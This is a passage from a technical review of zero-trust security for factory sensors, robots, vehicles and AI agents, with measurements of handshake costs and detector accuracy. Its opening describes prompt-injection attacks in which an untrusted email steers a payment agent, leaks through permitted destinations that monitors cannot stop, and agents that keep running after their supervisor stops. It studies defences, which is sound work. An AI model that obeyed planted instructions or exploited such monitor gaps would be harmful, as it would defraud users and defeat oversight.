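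AGENTCAP issues a capability for each action an agent tries to take. In the sample bank policy, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The system also checks where the recipient's details came from. It accepts an account number from the user's instructions but refuses one that appears only in an untrusted email. This sharply reduced successful attacks in benchmark tests, but someone still has to decide in advance which sources to trust and which details to check. Some of the remaining attacks used details that the policy didn't check. Others were meant only to make the agent give a misleading answer, which a check on actions doesn't cover.

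Even a careful policy can't prevent every leak. Suppose a monitor decides by who is acting, for what purpose, with what type of data, by what operation and to what destination, but doesn't check the data's content or amount. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a monitor can't stop a leak through a permitted destination that outsiders can read. For example, the purchasing agent may be allowed to send technical notes to the supplier. The actor, purpose, declared type of data, operation and destination are the same whether a note contains a bearing's dimensions or the factory's secret designs, so a monitor that permits the harmless note also permits the leak.

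Filtering the content for the secret data as well stopped every leak in their tests, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages. Permissions that are slightly too broad can also do a lot of damage. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the original grant, 30 of 45 simulated attacks succeeded, and the monitor enforced the faulty grant as written.

### Changes after the check

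A device can pass attestation and then change before it acts. Security specialists call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the example of sensors that measure a city's electricity use and have their software checked once a day. An attacker could install a program that reports false readings and restore the approved program just before each check.

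Checking at unpredictable times does not solve this, because the request arrives over the network, so the malware can detect it and erase itself before the check runs. Without that warning, a random check should catch malware that is present for six minutes in every hour one time in ten.

A small proposed addition to the chip records when the program memory last changed, and the device includes this record in its signed evidence. The malware can still erase itself, but it can't hide that the program changed between checks. The addition doesn't prevent the infection or undo false readings already sent, and a software update can't add it to an old sensor.

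An attacker can also leave the approved code alone and feed it hostile data. Embedded software is often written in C or C++, where an overlong input can overwrite neighbouring memory, including the record of which instruction comes next. The attacker can then run pieces of the approved program in the wrong order. Ordinary attestation misses this because the code hasn't changed, as *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) points out. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK*, also describe data-only attacks, in which the program follows a route that its own code allows. For example, an attacker might change a counter so that a robot repeats a movement fifty times instead of five.

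Runtime attestation is meant to catch such attacks by recording the path a program takes as it runs. Protected hardware or software logs each jump between parts of the code and signs the log, and a remote verifier examines it. Some versions also record the inputs. According to Ammar and colleagues, most of this research concerns simple embedded software, and few projects have built a verifier that can interpret the logs. Early designs saved space by sending only a hash of the path, but the number of possible paths grows exponentially, so the verifier may be unable to work out which one the hash represents. Newer designs send the whole log, which takes more storage and network traffic.

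Even a complete log of a hijacked AI agent might look normal. The program would call the language model, receive its answer and call the ordering function, just as its developers intended. If the log also recorded the inputs, it would include the planted text, but the verifier would still have to recognise that text as an attack.

Permissions can also change between check and use, which is why a stolen token stays useful until it expires. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a change in permissions must interrupt agents mid-task, and warns of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. In DelegateGuard, revoking one capability also revokes every capability derived from it, so a delivery agent that resumes after the manager has cancelled the job can't book the lorry.

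Checking more often narrows the gap but makes the device depend more on the verifier. Some runtime systems pause a device until the verifier confirms that it has received the log, so that malware can't delete the evidence. Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2026), in *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing*, found that one such design lengthened running times by 49 to 71 per cent on test programs that included software for a syringe pump and a rover. Their own design lets the program continue while the device sends the log, which reduced the increase to between 15 and 41 per cent. But if no reply arrives and the log's memory fills up, the device still has to wait. A working syringe pump that stopped because of a network fault could harm a patient.

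### When the policy engine does not answer

Suppose a request has to pass five components in turn, such as a gateway, an identity service, an attestation verifier, a policy engine and a policy administrator. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five are working with probability

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

One such component is down for almost 9 hours a year, and the chain of five is down for almost 44. The bearing job involves at least six requests. If each request depended on five components of its own, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that all 30 were working.

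In theory, spare copies greatly improve these figures. If two copies of a component fail independently and each is available 99.9 per cent of the time, both would be down only one-millionth of the time. But copies often share a network, a cloud provider or a set of rules, so one fault, such as a bad rule update, can disable both at once.

Rose and colleagues give similar warnings in NIST's text. In section 5.2, they note that no resource can connect to another without the policy administrator's permission, so an attacker who makes that component unreachable can disrupt the whole organisation. A hosting provider could cause the same disruption by accident. They recommend using a well-secured cloud service or keeping copies in several places, but say this reduces the risk without eliminating it. In appendix B, they warn that products from several vendors can depend on one another, so that one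 failure sets off others. A policy engine in the cloud might run normally but be unable to reach some of its enforcement points. They call for research into where such choke points are.

Branch offices and remote employees can often wait for a service to return, but a moving machine may not be able to. If no decision arrives, a system can either refuse the request (fail closed) or allow it (fail open).

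A robot may lose contact with the policy engine while its arm is inside a press. If the system fails closed and rejects the next command, the arm stays there, and if it also cuts the power, the robot may drop what it is holding. If the system fails open, the robot can finish, but so can a hijacked robot whose permission the engine has just withdrawn. Similarly, a vehicle that loses coverage in a tunnel might stop in a traffic lane if the system fails closed, or keep following a dispatcher whose credentials are no longer valid if it fails open.

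An attacker who jams the connection can halt a system that fails closed or avoid the checks in one that fails open.

Caching decisions is a compromise in which the enforcement point stores an approval and keeps applying it for a limited time. With a 20-minute limit, a machine approved just before the link fails can work through a 20-minute outage, but a machine whose permission the engine withdraws just after the link fails also keeps working for up to 20 minutes. No choice of limit avoids this trade-off. An enforcement point that is cut off can't detect whether the engine has revoked a permission, so it can't both keep machines working through every outage and enforce every revocation immediately.

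Signed credentials have the same limitation. A gateway can verify the signature on an AGENTCAP capability without contacting the issuer, but it needs current records to check whether the capability is still valid and how much of its budget remains. A vehicle with a stock of pseudonym certificates can keep signing safety messages in the tunnel, but it won't receive updates on other vehicles' revocations until it leaves.

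The factory can also run a policy engine on site, so that losing the internet connection doesn't stop the press. During an outage, the local engine will miss new threat reports and revocations from outside. It is also one more system to protect, and an attacker who took it over could approve requests that the main engine would refuse.

For machines that move, the best answer is probably a safe fallback state for each activity. The robot's own controller could withdraw the arm slowly along a path approved before the movement began, put down the bearing and refuse new work. The vehicle could use its own sensors to leave the tunnel and park at the next safe place, without accepting a new route. The factory gate could stay closed to vehicles but still let people out.

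A stop command should also work without the policy engine, like an emergency stop button, although someone might misuse it to interrupt production. A start command should need a recent approval. An attacker could then halt the factory by cutting the connection, but couldn't use the outage to start the press while the robot's arm was inside.

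## Measurements of delay, energy use and other costs

Security checks take time and energy even when every component works. A sensor uses battery power to prove its identity, a robot waits while software decrypts its messages, and a vehicle in heavy traffic may receive signatures faster than it can verify them. Engineers have measured many of these effects, mostly on new equipment in laboratories. A check that a sensor can easily run every ten minutes may take a hundred times longer than a press controller can wait.

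### A sensor's handshake

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on a temporary key and at least one of them proves its identity. The handshake uses public-key cryptography, which takes a lot of computation for a small chip. Protecting each reading afterwards with the temporary key takes much less computation.

Gillot, Buchanan and Turino (2026), in *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers*, measured handshakes on three microcontroller boards and a small Linux computer. They timed 1,000 handshakes over home Wi-Fi for each combination of algorithms. To measure energy, they ran each combination for three minutes with the board powered through a USB power meter, then subtracted the board's idle use. The energy figures below are converted from their results in handshakes per joule. All five rows use ECDSA signatures. X25519 and P-256 are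 conventional ways to agree on a key, and ML-KEM-512 is a method designed to withstand quantum computers.

| Board | Key agreement | Time | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pico W | X25519 | 350 ms | 13.8 mJ |
| Pico W | ML-KEM-512 | 209 ms | 6.5 mJ |
| Pico 2 W | X25519 | 72 ms | 3.4 mJ |
| ESP32 | X25519 | 999 ms | 62 mJ |
| ESP32 | P-256 | 126 ms | 19 mJ |

The ESP32 has the fastest clock of the three boards but the slowest X25519 handshake. The encryption library has hand-tuned X25519 code for the Pico 2 W's processor but only generic code for the ESP32's. Switching the ESP32 to P-256, which its hardware can speed up, makes the handshake eight times faster. A factory that chose its algorithm from benchmarks of other hardware could therefore add most of a second to each connection without improving security.

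To convert this into battery life, suppose that the bearing sensor runs on two AA cells holding about 27,000 joules, and that they would last two years without any handshakes. The sensor then uses about 37 joules a day. With the Pico W's X25519 handshake at 13.8 millijoules, the battery would last as follows:

| New handshake | Energy for handshakes per day | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 730 days |
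| Every 10 minutes | 2.0 J | 693 days |
| Every minute | 19.8 J | 475 days |
| Every second | 1,188 J | 22 days |

A sensor that reports every ten minutes could reauthenticate for every reading and lose only about five weeks of battery life in two years. A vibration sensor that reports every second has to keep its connection open.

The real loss would be larger. The boards in the test were always on, whereas a battery sensor sleeps between readings and has to wake up and rejoin the network, which may well use more energy than the handshake. The device Gillot and colleagues measured verified the server's signature without checking who issued the certificate. In mutual TLS, the sensor also has to produce its own signature.

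Figures from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same chip. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) puts a P-256 key agreement on the Pico W's processor at 48.9 millijoules, more than twice the power meter's reading for a whole P-256 handshake. The paper calculated energy from the running time and the power stated in the chip's datasheet, so its figure includes energy that an idle board would have used anyway.

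Packet loss can affect energy use more than any choice of algorithm. *PQC Migration of IPsec* (2026) measured handshakes for IPsec, another protocol for encrypted connections, and found that they used 349 to 475 millijoules under ideal conditions. With 5 per cent packet loss, one version that ran over UDP, which leaves the application to detect lost packets, used 3,620 to 6,522 millijoules. A version over TCP, which resends lost packets itself, stayed below 1,100 millijoules even at 10 per cent loss. Radio conditions are probably worse in a press hall full of metal and electric motors than in a home with Wi-Fi.

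### Cheaper ways to reconnect

Session resumption lets a device reuse a secret from an earlier session and skip most of the public-key work. *Solving the Post-Quantum Control Plane Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on mobile network equipment, finds that a full handshake uses about 20 times as much energy as a resumed one. If that held for the sensor with a handshake every minute, its battery would last 711 days instead of 475. The ratio is probably smaller on a sensor, because resumption doesn't save the energy needed to switch on the radio. Moving machines also benefit less. The same paper reports that resumption saves 85 per cent of the energy for stationary equipment and 38 per cent at motorway speed.

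Resumption fits poorly with zero trust because the sensor doesn't present its certificate again. If the factory has revoked the certificate since the last full handshake, the gateway will detect this only if it checks for revocation separately. Bodenhausen, Mangel and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional TLS Handshake Caching for Constrained Industrial IoT Scenarios*, also object to resumption because it ties each new connection cryptographically to the original one, so devices still need frequent full handshakes. In their alternative, both ends store each other's certificates and omit them from later handshakes, but the device still proves each time that it holds its key. This cut the data sent by up to 61.1 per cent but the computation by at most 8.5 per cent, since certificates make up most of the data but require little of the computation.

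EDHOC is a handshake for small devices. It sets up keys for OSCORE, which protects individual messages even when they pass through intermediaries. *EDHOC is a New Security Handshake Standard* (López Pérez, Selander and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements in which EDHOC sent 7.75 times less data than DTLS 1.3, the version of TLS for networks that may lose messages, and took 1.9 times less energy and time.

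Much of the saving in data comes from leaving certificates out. The embedded-software company Ac6 lists the results of one EDHOC library:

| Handshake | Bytes sent |
|---|---|
| DTLS 1.3 | 1,500 |
| TLS 1.3 | 1,371 |
| EDHOC, exchanging certificates | 808 |
| EDHOC, certificates installed beforehand | 242 |
| EDHOC, fixed keys installed beforehand | 101 |

The smallest handshakes require the factory to load each device's credentials in advance, and automatic enrolment is meant to avoid that per-device work. These handshakes may still be the only option on some networks. LoRaWAN, a long-range radio system for sensors, carries at most 256 bytes per message, according to Bodenhausen and colleagues, so even one certificate has to be split across several messages.

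A protocol that sends fewer bytes can still be slow on a slow chip. In the same benchmarks, an EDHOC handshake with certificates took 0.4 seconds on an ESP32 and 11.7 seconds on a chip running at 16 megahertz. A software update can reduce the delay without new hardware. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) reports that one release of ESPHome, a system for home devices, cut its handshake from about 580 to 300 milliseconds on an older chip.

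### Proxies between services

The factory's ordering system runs on servers, where cryptography adds little overhead. The proxies that enforce the rules add considerably more. Together, these proxies form a service mesh, a layer that handles all traffic between services.

Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Comparison of Service Mesh Frameworks*, tested four meshes in a cloud cluster. A load generator sent requests to a simple server that waited 200 milliseconds before each reply, to imitate real work. They first switched on mutual TLS without a mesh, which lengthened the slowest 1 per cent of responses by up to 3 per cent. It also increased processor and memory use by up to 100 per cent. Then they added each mesh in turn, at 3,200 requests a second over 1,600 connections:

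| Set-up | Delay exceeded by 1 response in 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No mesh | 0.22 s | |
| Istio Ambient | 0.24 s | 8% |
| Linkerd | 0.31 s | 33% |
| Cilium | 0.44 s | 99% |
| Istio with sidecars | 0.60 s | 166% |

Parsing web requests slowed Istio far more than encryption did. Turning off mutual TLS barely changed its throughput, but when the testers also stopped the proxies from parsing each request, throughput rose nearly fivefold. This is a problem for zero trust because a proxy has to read a request to apply a rule such as "may add readings but may not delete them". A mesh that checks only who is connecting can handle more requests but can't enforce such a rule. Cilium saved work by not encrypting traffic between services on the same machine, which means trusting that traffic because of its location.

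*MANATEE* (2026), which tested service meshes for software in mobile networks, found a similar percentage increase. Istio's sidecars added 60 to 75 per cent to the delay, but this was well below a millisecond because the services already answered quickly. Percentages alone are therefore a poor guide to the practical effect. Even the 0.38 seconds that Istio added in the slower test hardly matters for an AI agent that spends several seconds choosing a bearing.

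Delays build up when one order passes through many services. If an order visits ten services in turn, and each is independently slow for one request in a hundred, about 10 per cent of orders will meet at least one slow response.

The 3 per cent figure for mutual TLS also depends on connections staying open. Each connection in the test carried two requests a second for up to five minutes, so hundreds of requests could share one handshake. Under the 15- to 30-minute limit that Chandramouli and Butcher mention, the handshake would add even less to each request. A policy that required a new handshake for every request would lose this benefit.

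### Robots that pass messages all the time

Many robots run on ROS 2, an open-source system in which separate programs for the camera, the arm and the planner continuously exchange messages using a standard called DDS. If developers switch on its security extensions, DDS also authenticates the programs, encrypts their messages and limits which kinds of message each program may send or receive.

Kim (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, measured the delay and throughput of ROS 2 over wired and wireless networks, with the DDS extensions and with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between two machines. The paper warns that badly chosen security settings can significantly reduce performance and cause security failures. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compared the mean delay over a million messages with no protection, with the DDS extensions,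 with a VPN, and with both together. It states that using both takes the most computing power and adds the most delay.

For a robot that reaches into a press, the longest delays matter more than the average. If its controller expects a command every 10 milliseconds, an average delay of 1 millisecond is harmless, but a command that arrives 50 milliseconds late could leave the arm moving on old instructions. At 100 commands a second, if one command in ten thousand were that late, this would happen about once every 100 seconds. A useful test for robots would report the longest delays and run the camera and planner at the same time, since they compete with the encryption for the processor.

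The programs should authenticate when they connect and protect later messages with shared keys. A shared key shows that a command came from the planner, but not that the factory still permits the repair. The robot could check that permission with the policy engine before it reaches into the press and again after it has withdrawn, since a half-second delay does no harm at either point.

### Signatures in traffic

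Each vehicle sends ten signed safety messages a second, so the haulier's vehicle receives 1,000 signatures a second when 100 others are in range. If it checks them one at a time, it has 1 millisecond for each, or a third of a millisecond at a busy junction with 300 vehicles in range. If it falls behind, it will verify a warning too late to brake.

Current vehicles can use signature hardware built for this rate, but quantum computers threaten ECDSA, the signature method that the main US standard for vehicle messages requires, and its replacements produce larger signatures. An ECDSA signature takes 64 bytes. A signature from ML-DSA-44, one of the replacements, takes 2,420 bytes, according to *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026).

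For 100 vehicles each sending ten messages a second, ECDSA signatures alone use about 0.5 megabits a second, and ML-DSA-44 signatures would use about 19. A common setting for vehicle radio gives all the vehicles in range 6 megabits a second to share, so the ML-DSA-44 signatures would not fit, even without the messages themselves.

Certificates make messages larger still. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) calculates that a message with a certificate and both conventional and post-quantum signatures would take 6,516 bytes with ML-DSA-44 and 2,765 with Falcon-512, a more compact method. The paper's own scheme would reduce this to 1,644 bytes. Vehicles can also save space by attaching the full certificate only occasionally, but a vehicle that has just come into range must then wait for one before it can check the sender's messages.

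Large messages are also lost more often, because the network splits them into fragments and losing one fragment loses the whole message. *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications* (2026) describes a warning signed with ML-DSA-65 that needs three fragments. If 1 per cent of fragments are lost, 3 per cent of these warnings fail on the first attempt. The paper's own scheme uses group signatures, which prove that a sender belongs to a group of approved vehicles without revealing which one it is. A vehicle must first announce itself in a 25-fragment message, which would fail 22 per cent of the time at the same loss rate. It does this only once per radio cell, and its later warnings are no larger than ordinary ML-DSA-65 ones.

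Group signatures are also slow to verify. Each took 11 milliseconds in the same tests, so a processor doing nothing else could check about 90 a second, enough for nine vehicles sending at the full rate. The scheme therefore uses group signatures only for the announcement.

A vehicle could verify the signatures only on messages that might make it act, such as a braking warning from the lorry ahead, and skip those from a car driving away on the far side of the road. It would then have to keep unverified messages out of its decisions.

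### A few milliseconds in the factory

Industrial controllers often have the tightest limits on delay. In electrical substations, some messages that tell a circuit breaker to open must arrive within about 3 milliseconds. Suppose the press controller exchanges messages with its safety sensors every 4 milliseconds. The fastest X25519 handshake in the microcontroller table, on the Pico 2 W, would last 18 of those cycles, and the one on the Pico W would last 87.

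Public-key signatures on individual messages are also slow on such chips. The benchmark of the Pico W's processor implies that it takes about half a second to create an ECDSA key, sign with it and verify the signature. A message authentication code, a short tag computed with a key that both ends already share, probably takes well under a millisecond. The controllers could therefore do the slow public-key work once, before production starts, and attach a tag to each message while the press runs.

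A remote policy decision doesn't fit into a 4-millisecond cycle either. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a request to a policy engine 400 kilometres away and the response would take up the whole cycle, even if the engine decided instantly. An engine inside the factory avoids the long distance, but the controller would still have to wait for the network, the proxies and the engine's queue. So the policy engine can decide who may start the press or change its program, but the controller has to run each cycle on permission it already has.

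### What governments ask of operational technology

Operational technology (OT) means computers that sense or control physical processes, such as those in factories, power grids and water works. Two recent US documents explain how zero trust should apply to OT, and both make large allowances for it.

The first is *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, published in November 2025 by the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department. It applies to the department's own control systems, but separate guidance covers weapon systems and the most critical defence infrastructure. MeriTalk's *DoD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* counts 105 activities in it, 84 at the required minimum or "target" level and 21 at the "advanced" level.

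The target level, which is the minimum, requires users to authenticate at the start of every session and several times during it. Machines that support certificates must have them, and unauthorised machines must have no access. The behaviour of people and machines must also be monitored where appropriate. Two other activities are classed as advanced: continuous authentication, in which the system monitors individual transactions, and what the guidance calls confidence scoring, which is close to a trust score. The department says that advanced activities may be technically or procedurally infeasible within a strict time frame. The two features that most distinguish zero trust from an ordinary log-in are therefore long-term goals for its factories and power systems.

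The exemptions are broad. If a device can't hold a certificate, its owner can mark it for retirement or document a risk-based exception. If it can't authenticate periodically, the owner must put other safeguards in place, which may be procedural rather than technical. If an isolated system can't receive threat reports, its owner may drop that requirement by giving a written reason. A plant full of old controllers might meet the target level largely through documented exceptions.

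The guidance requires a "break-glass" mechanism that lets operators return controllers to their insecure protocols when a critical mission demands it. Because this mechanism is attractive to attackers, the department requires safeguards against its misuse. It also calls for a person to approve automated changes to OT network rules, because a mistaken block could stop a process or endanger someone.

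The second document is *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 29 April 2026 with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. It offers advice that any organisation can use. It calls the blanket application of office-style zero trust to operational technology (OT) "neither reasonable nor feasible", because these systems must run safely for decades and many have no security features.

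CISA and its partners report that most operational technology (OT) networks operate without authentication or encryption. They recommend adding authentication before encryption. Forging a press's temperature reading could damage the press, while seeing the reading would tell an attacker little. Signed messages also remain readable if a certificate expires, so the process can continue, whereas a failed encrypted connection might stop it. Traffic that enters or leaves the control network still requires encryption. Public-key signatures are slow on small chips, so fast control loops will usually have to authenticate messages using tags made with a shared key.

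For devices that can't authenticate, the agencies recommend a gateway that wraps the old protocol in TLS. They also recommend that people log in through a jump host, a single hardened computer that requires multi-factor authentication before anyone can reach the controllers. Both measures leave some trust behind the gateway, as does NIST's design for simple devices. The agencies also insist on emergency access and advise that each zone depend as little as possible on outside networks. That advice weighs against running the policy engine in a distant cloud, although the agencies don't say so explicitly.

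### Equipment already in service

Reliable measurements would be most useful for old equipment, but they are also hardest to get there. CISA warns that an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline. Measuring a handshake on a 20-year-old press controller would risk stopping the press, and adding software to it could void the warranty. The owner could test a spare controller instead, if one still exists, but the spare may have different firmware and won't be part of a system with 20 years of undocumented changes.

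A device may have too little memory to complete a handshake, in which case its delay and energy use can't be measured. The Pico W, a recent board, has 264 kilobytes of memory and ran out during handshakes with the larger quantum-resistant signatures. Many controllers in service have less memory and also need it to run a machine. Gillot and colleagues list conditions their figures don't cover, including certificate renewal, firmware updates, poor networks and other work running at the same time. A laboratory test of a thousand handshakes also doesn't cover what happens when a certificate expires in the twelfth year, after the person who installed it has retired.

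The measurements allow a rough estimate of how often each new machine could be checked. The time budgets and intervals below are estimates for the factory example, and the overheads come from the tests.

| Machine | Time budget | Measured overhead | Feasible checking interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery sensor | 10 minutes between readings | Handshake of 72 to 999 ms and 3 to 62 mJ | New handshake at every reading |
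| Cloud service | Tenths of a second per request | Mutual TLS up to 3%; mesh from under 1 ms to 380 ms | Rules at every request; identity every 15 to 30 minutes |
| Robot | 10 ms per command | Greatest with DDS extensions and VPN together | Permission before each movement into the press |
| Vehicle | 1 ms per message with 100 vehicles nearby | 11 ms to verify one post-quantum group signature | Every message that could make it act |
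| Press controller | 4 ms per cycle | Handshake of 72 to 350 ms on comparable small chips | Tag on every message; identity at start-up and planned stops |

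## Tests of how well devices and requests can be judged

A factory that rechecks its sensors every ten minutes gains little if the check can't tell a sound sensor from a compromised one. Researchers have tested software that recognises devices by their radio signals or network traffic, detects vehicles that send false messages, or decides whether to grant access requests. The software is often accurate under the conditions it was trained in, but its accuracy can fall sharply when the day or place changes, or when an attacker adapts to it.

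### Recognising a device by its radio

Small manufacturing flaws make each radio transmitter distort its signal in a slightly different way. A receiver can learn this pattern, called a radio fingerprint, and use it to recognise the device. The method would suit an old bearing sensor with nowhere safe to store a key, because the recognition is done entirely by the receiver.

Radio fingerprints are not always stable. In earlier studies, software trained to identify radios from one day's signals was about 50 percentage points less accurate on another day's, which the researchers mostly blamed on changes in the surroundings. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, ruled out the surroundings by connecting six transmitters to a receiver by cable. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent while the radios stayed on, but only about 50 per cent after they were switched off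 and on again. In wireless tests, processing the signals differently raised accuracy from about 45 to 85 per cent.

Temperature also affects how accurately software can identify a device from its radio signals. In *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) recorded signals from 12 Bluetooth devices of the same model for 20 minutes after switching them on, as they warmed from about 30 to 56°C. They trained the software on the first three minutes and tested it on the later signals, both in the same place and with a metal obstacle in the way. Random guessing would identify the right device 8 per cent of the time.

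| What the software used | Same place, device warm | Metal obstacle, device warm |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | About 40% | About 20% |
| Signal with the frequency error removed | About 90% | About 60% |
| Signal and device temperature | 97% | About 92% |

The best method relies on each device to report its own temperature, and an impostor could report whatever temperature helped most.

The receiver's own flaws become part of the fingerprint. In *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2022), accuracy with a cheap receiver fell by more than 40 per cent from the second day, while accuracy with a better receiver stayed stable. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) tested software on later days and on receivers it had not been trained on. The best method was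 right 65 to 70 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent on average after training on five receivers. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) cites an experiment in which a new environment cut accuracy from 85 to 9 per cent.

A little fresh data helps a model identify devices. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) describes a pretrained model adjusted with 20 packets from each pairing of device and receiver. On one receiver, its accuracy was 86.3 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent without the pretraining. The factory would still need another way to confirm that those 20 packets came from the right sensor.

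Even 97 per cent accuracy is low for access control. A sensor that reports every ten minutes sends 144 readings a day, so the software would attribute about four of them to the wrong device. With 1,000 sensors, it would make more than 4,000 mistakes a day. The software in the Bluetooth test also had to choose one of 12 known devices, so its score doesn't measure how often it would reject an unfamiliar device.

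Attackers can also copy a fingerprint. In *Replicating the Signature* (2026), Albousayri and Hamdaoui imitated a Bluetooth device's fingerprint while sending messages they chose. They used different radio hardware and had no access to the software they were trying to fool. The attack worked over the air and succeeded much more often than earlier methods. Malware on the genuine sensor wouldn't need to copy the fingerprint, since it would transmit through the sensor's own radio.

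### Recognising a device by its traffic

Malware might still change when and where a device sends data, or how much it sends. *Generalizable IoT Traffic Representations for Cross-Network Device Identification* (Sivanathan, Warren and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 18 million traffic records from cameras, speakers, smart plugs and similar devices, collected in 2016 and 2025. The software condenses each record, including its addresses, timing, packet sizes and opening bytes, into 40 numbers. It then uses five records in a row to identify the type of device.

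The classifier's F1 score combines how many devices of a type it finds with how often it is right when it names that type, and a perfect score is 1. On the 2025 network where the classifier was trained, the best version scored 0.91. On another campus, without retraining, the versions scored between 0.62 and 0.80. The best of them still recognised six of the ten device types more than 80 per cent of the time, but an Ikea hub only 30 per cent of the time. A hub's traffic depends on which lamps and switches connect to it. A factory gateway that serves a group of old sensors would probably be hard to recognise for the same reason.

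The software can also make mistakes when a healthy device behaves in a new way. In the 2016 data, it recognised a digital photo frame only 56 per cent of the time, partly because people uploaded photos during the test period but not during training. *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based IoT Device Identification Models for Security Applications* (Maali, Alrawi and McCann, 2025) attributes such failures to the assumption that devices stay the same, when real ones switch between modes and change over time.

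Firmware updates are one such change. Andrews and Armour (2025), in *IoT Firmware Version Identification Using Transfer Learning with Twin Neural Networks*, recorded traffic from 12 devices for 11 days across several firmware versions. They trained a neural network to compare traffic samples, and it could detect subtle differences between versions. A factory could use this to find sensors that have missed a security patch. But if an update changes a sensor's traffic, a policy engine that checks for unusual traffic might flag every sensor on the day the factory patches them. *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* (2026) identified devices within seconds in a laboratory, but left the effects of updates and deliberate disguise to future work.

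Most of these methods do not measure what the policy engine has to assess, such as whether a device has been hijacked. Sivanathan and colleagues' software can identify a device as a camera but cannot detect whether somebody has taken it over. It would probably also miss false readings from a hijacked bearing sensor that kept to its usual schedule.

### Vehicles that send false messages

Tests on vehicles measure this more directly, because the researchers know which messages are false. Many use *VeReMi* (2018), a public set of simulated vehicle messages that covers five ways of falsifying position. The *VeReMi* paper tested two simple checks, one based on how far away a sender could plausibly be and one on its speed, and found that they caught different attacks.

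*VeReMi Extension* (2020) added realistic sensor errors and more attacks. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, and included 15 attacks, such as pretending to brake, sending old messages and inventing a traffic jam. It used separate areas of the city for training and testing, so that a detector couldn't succeed by learning particular streets. These attacks were harder to detect than those in the 2020 data.

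Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, compared two detectors on five kinds of misbehaviour from the VeReMi dataset. Their detector judges messages in sequence and considers its earlier decisions. The other, XGBoost, combines many decision trees. The table gives accuracy with complete data and with 20 per cent of the values missing at random, as might happen when buildings block signals or sensors fail.

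| False message | Sequence detector | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Same position every time | 99%, then 82% | 92%, then 62% |
| True position plus a fixed error | 99%, then 89% | 78%, then 73% |
| Random position | 98%, then 92% | 83%, then 62% |
| Random speed | 100%, then 89% | 99%, then 85% |
| True but delayed | 91%, then 89% | 80%, then 74% |

The sequence detector looks better throughout. Sedar and Kalalas then tested an attacker who knows what normal data looks like, but not how the detector works, and fills the gaps with values that seem ordinary. They tested this only with random speeds. The attacker evaded the sequence detector in 58 to 78 per cent of attempts and XGBoost in 0.3 to 35 per cent. The sequence detector's overall accuracy was still 88 to 93 per cent, so a buyer who saw only that figure would not know how easily an attacker could evade it.

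XGBoost lost its advantage when the attacker interfered with data that had been complete. Its F1 score fell abruptly from 0.98 to 0.83 because it began to flag many legitimate messages, while the sequence detector's score declined gradually from 1.00 to 0.93.

Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues, in *VEHIGAN*, designed a detector to counter such attackers. It learns what honest driving looks like and flags departures from it. For each judgement it uses a random selection from a group of trained models, which makes it harder to tailor a message to any one of them. They simulated 35 kinds of misbehaviour by vehicles with valid credentials, and their detector did best on 20 of them. They also tested it against attackers who knew every detail of the models and attackers who had to practise on a substitute model. Against one strong adaptive attack, the design reduced the false-alarm rate by about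 92 per cent.

These datasets contain a far higher share of attackers than real roads presumably do. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) gives the share of misbehaving vehicles in VeReMi as 30 per cent, and in VeReMi NextGen it is 20 per cent. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest vehicles. If 30 per cent of vehicles are attackers, 89 per cent of its flags will be correct, but if only one vehicle in 1,000 is an attacker, fewer than 2 per cent will be.

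The volume of messages adds to the problem. At 1,000 messages a second, a detector that was 99 per cent accurate on each one would make ten mistakes a second. It could combine several messages before giving a result, but a vehicle that has to decide whether to brake may not have time to wait.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Missing a false position from a distant car may do no harm, but believing a false braking warning on a motorway could cause a crash. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) points out that some earlier test systems measured detection and reporting but not how vehicles moved. Hermann and colleagues added the attacks after simulating the traffic, so no car in their data brakes because of a false warning.

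### A policy engine made of language models

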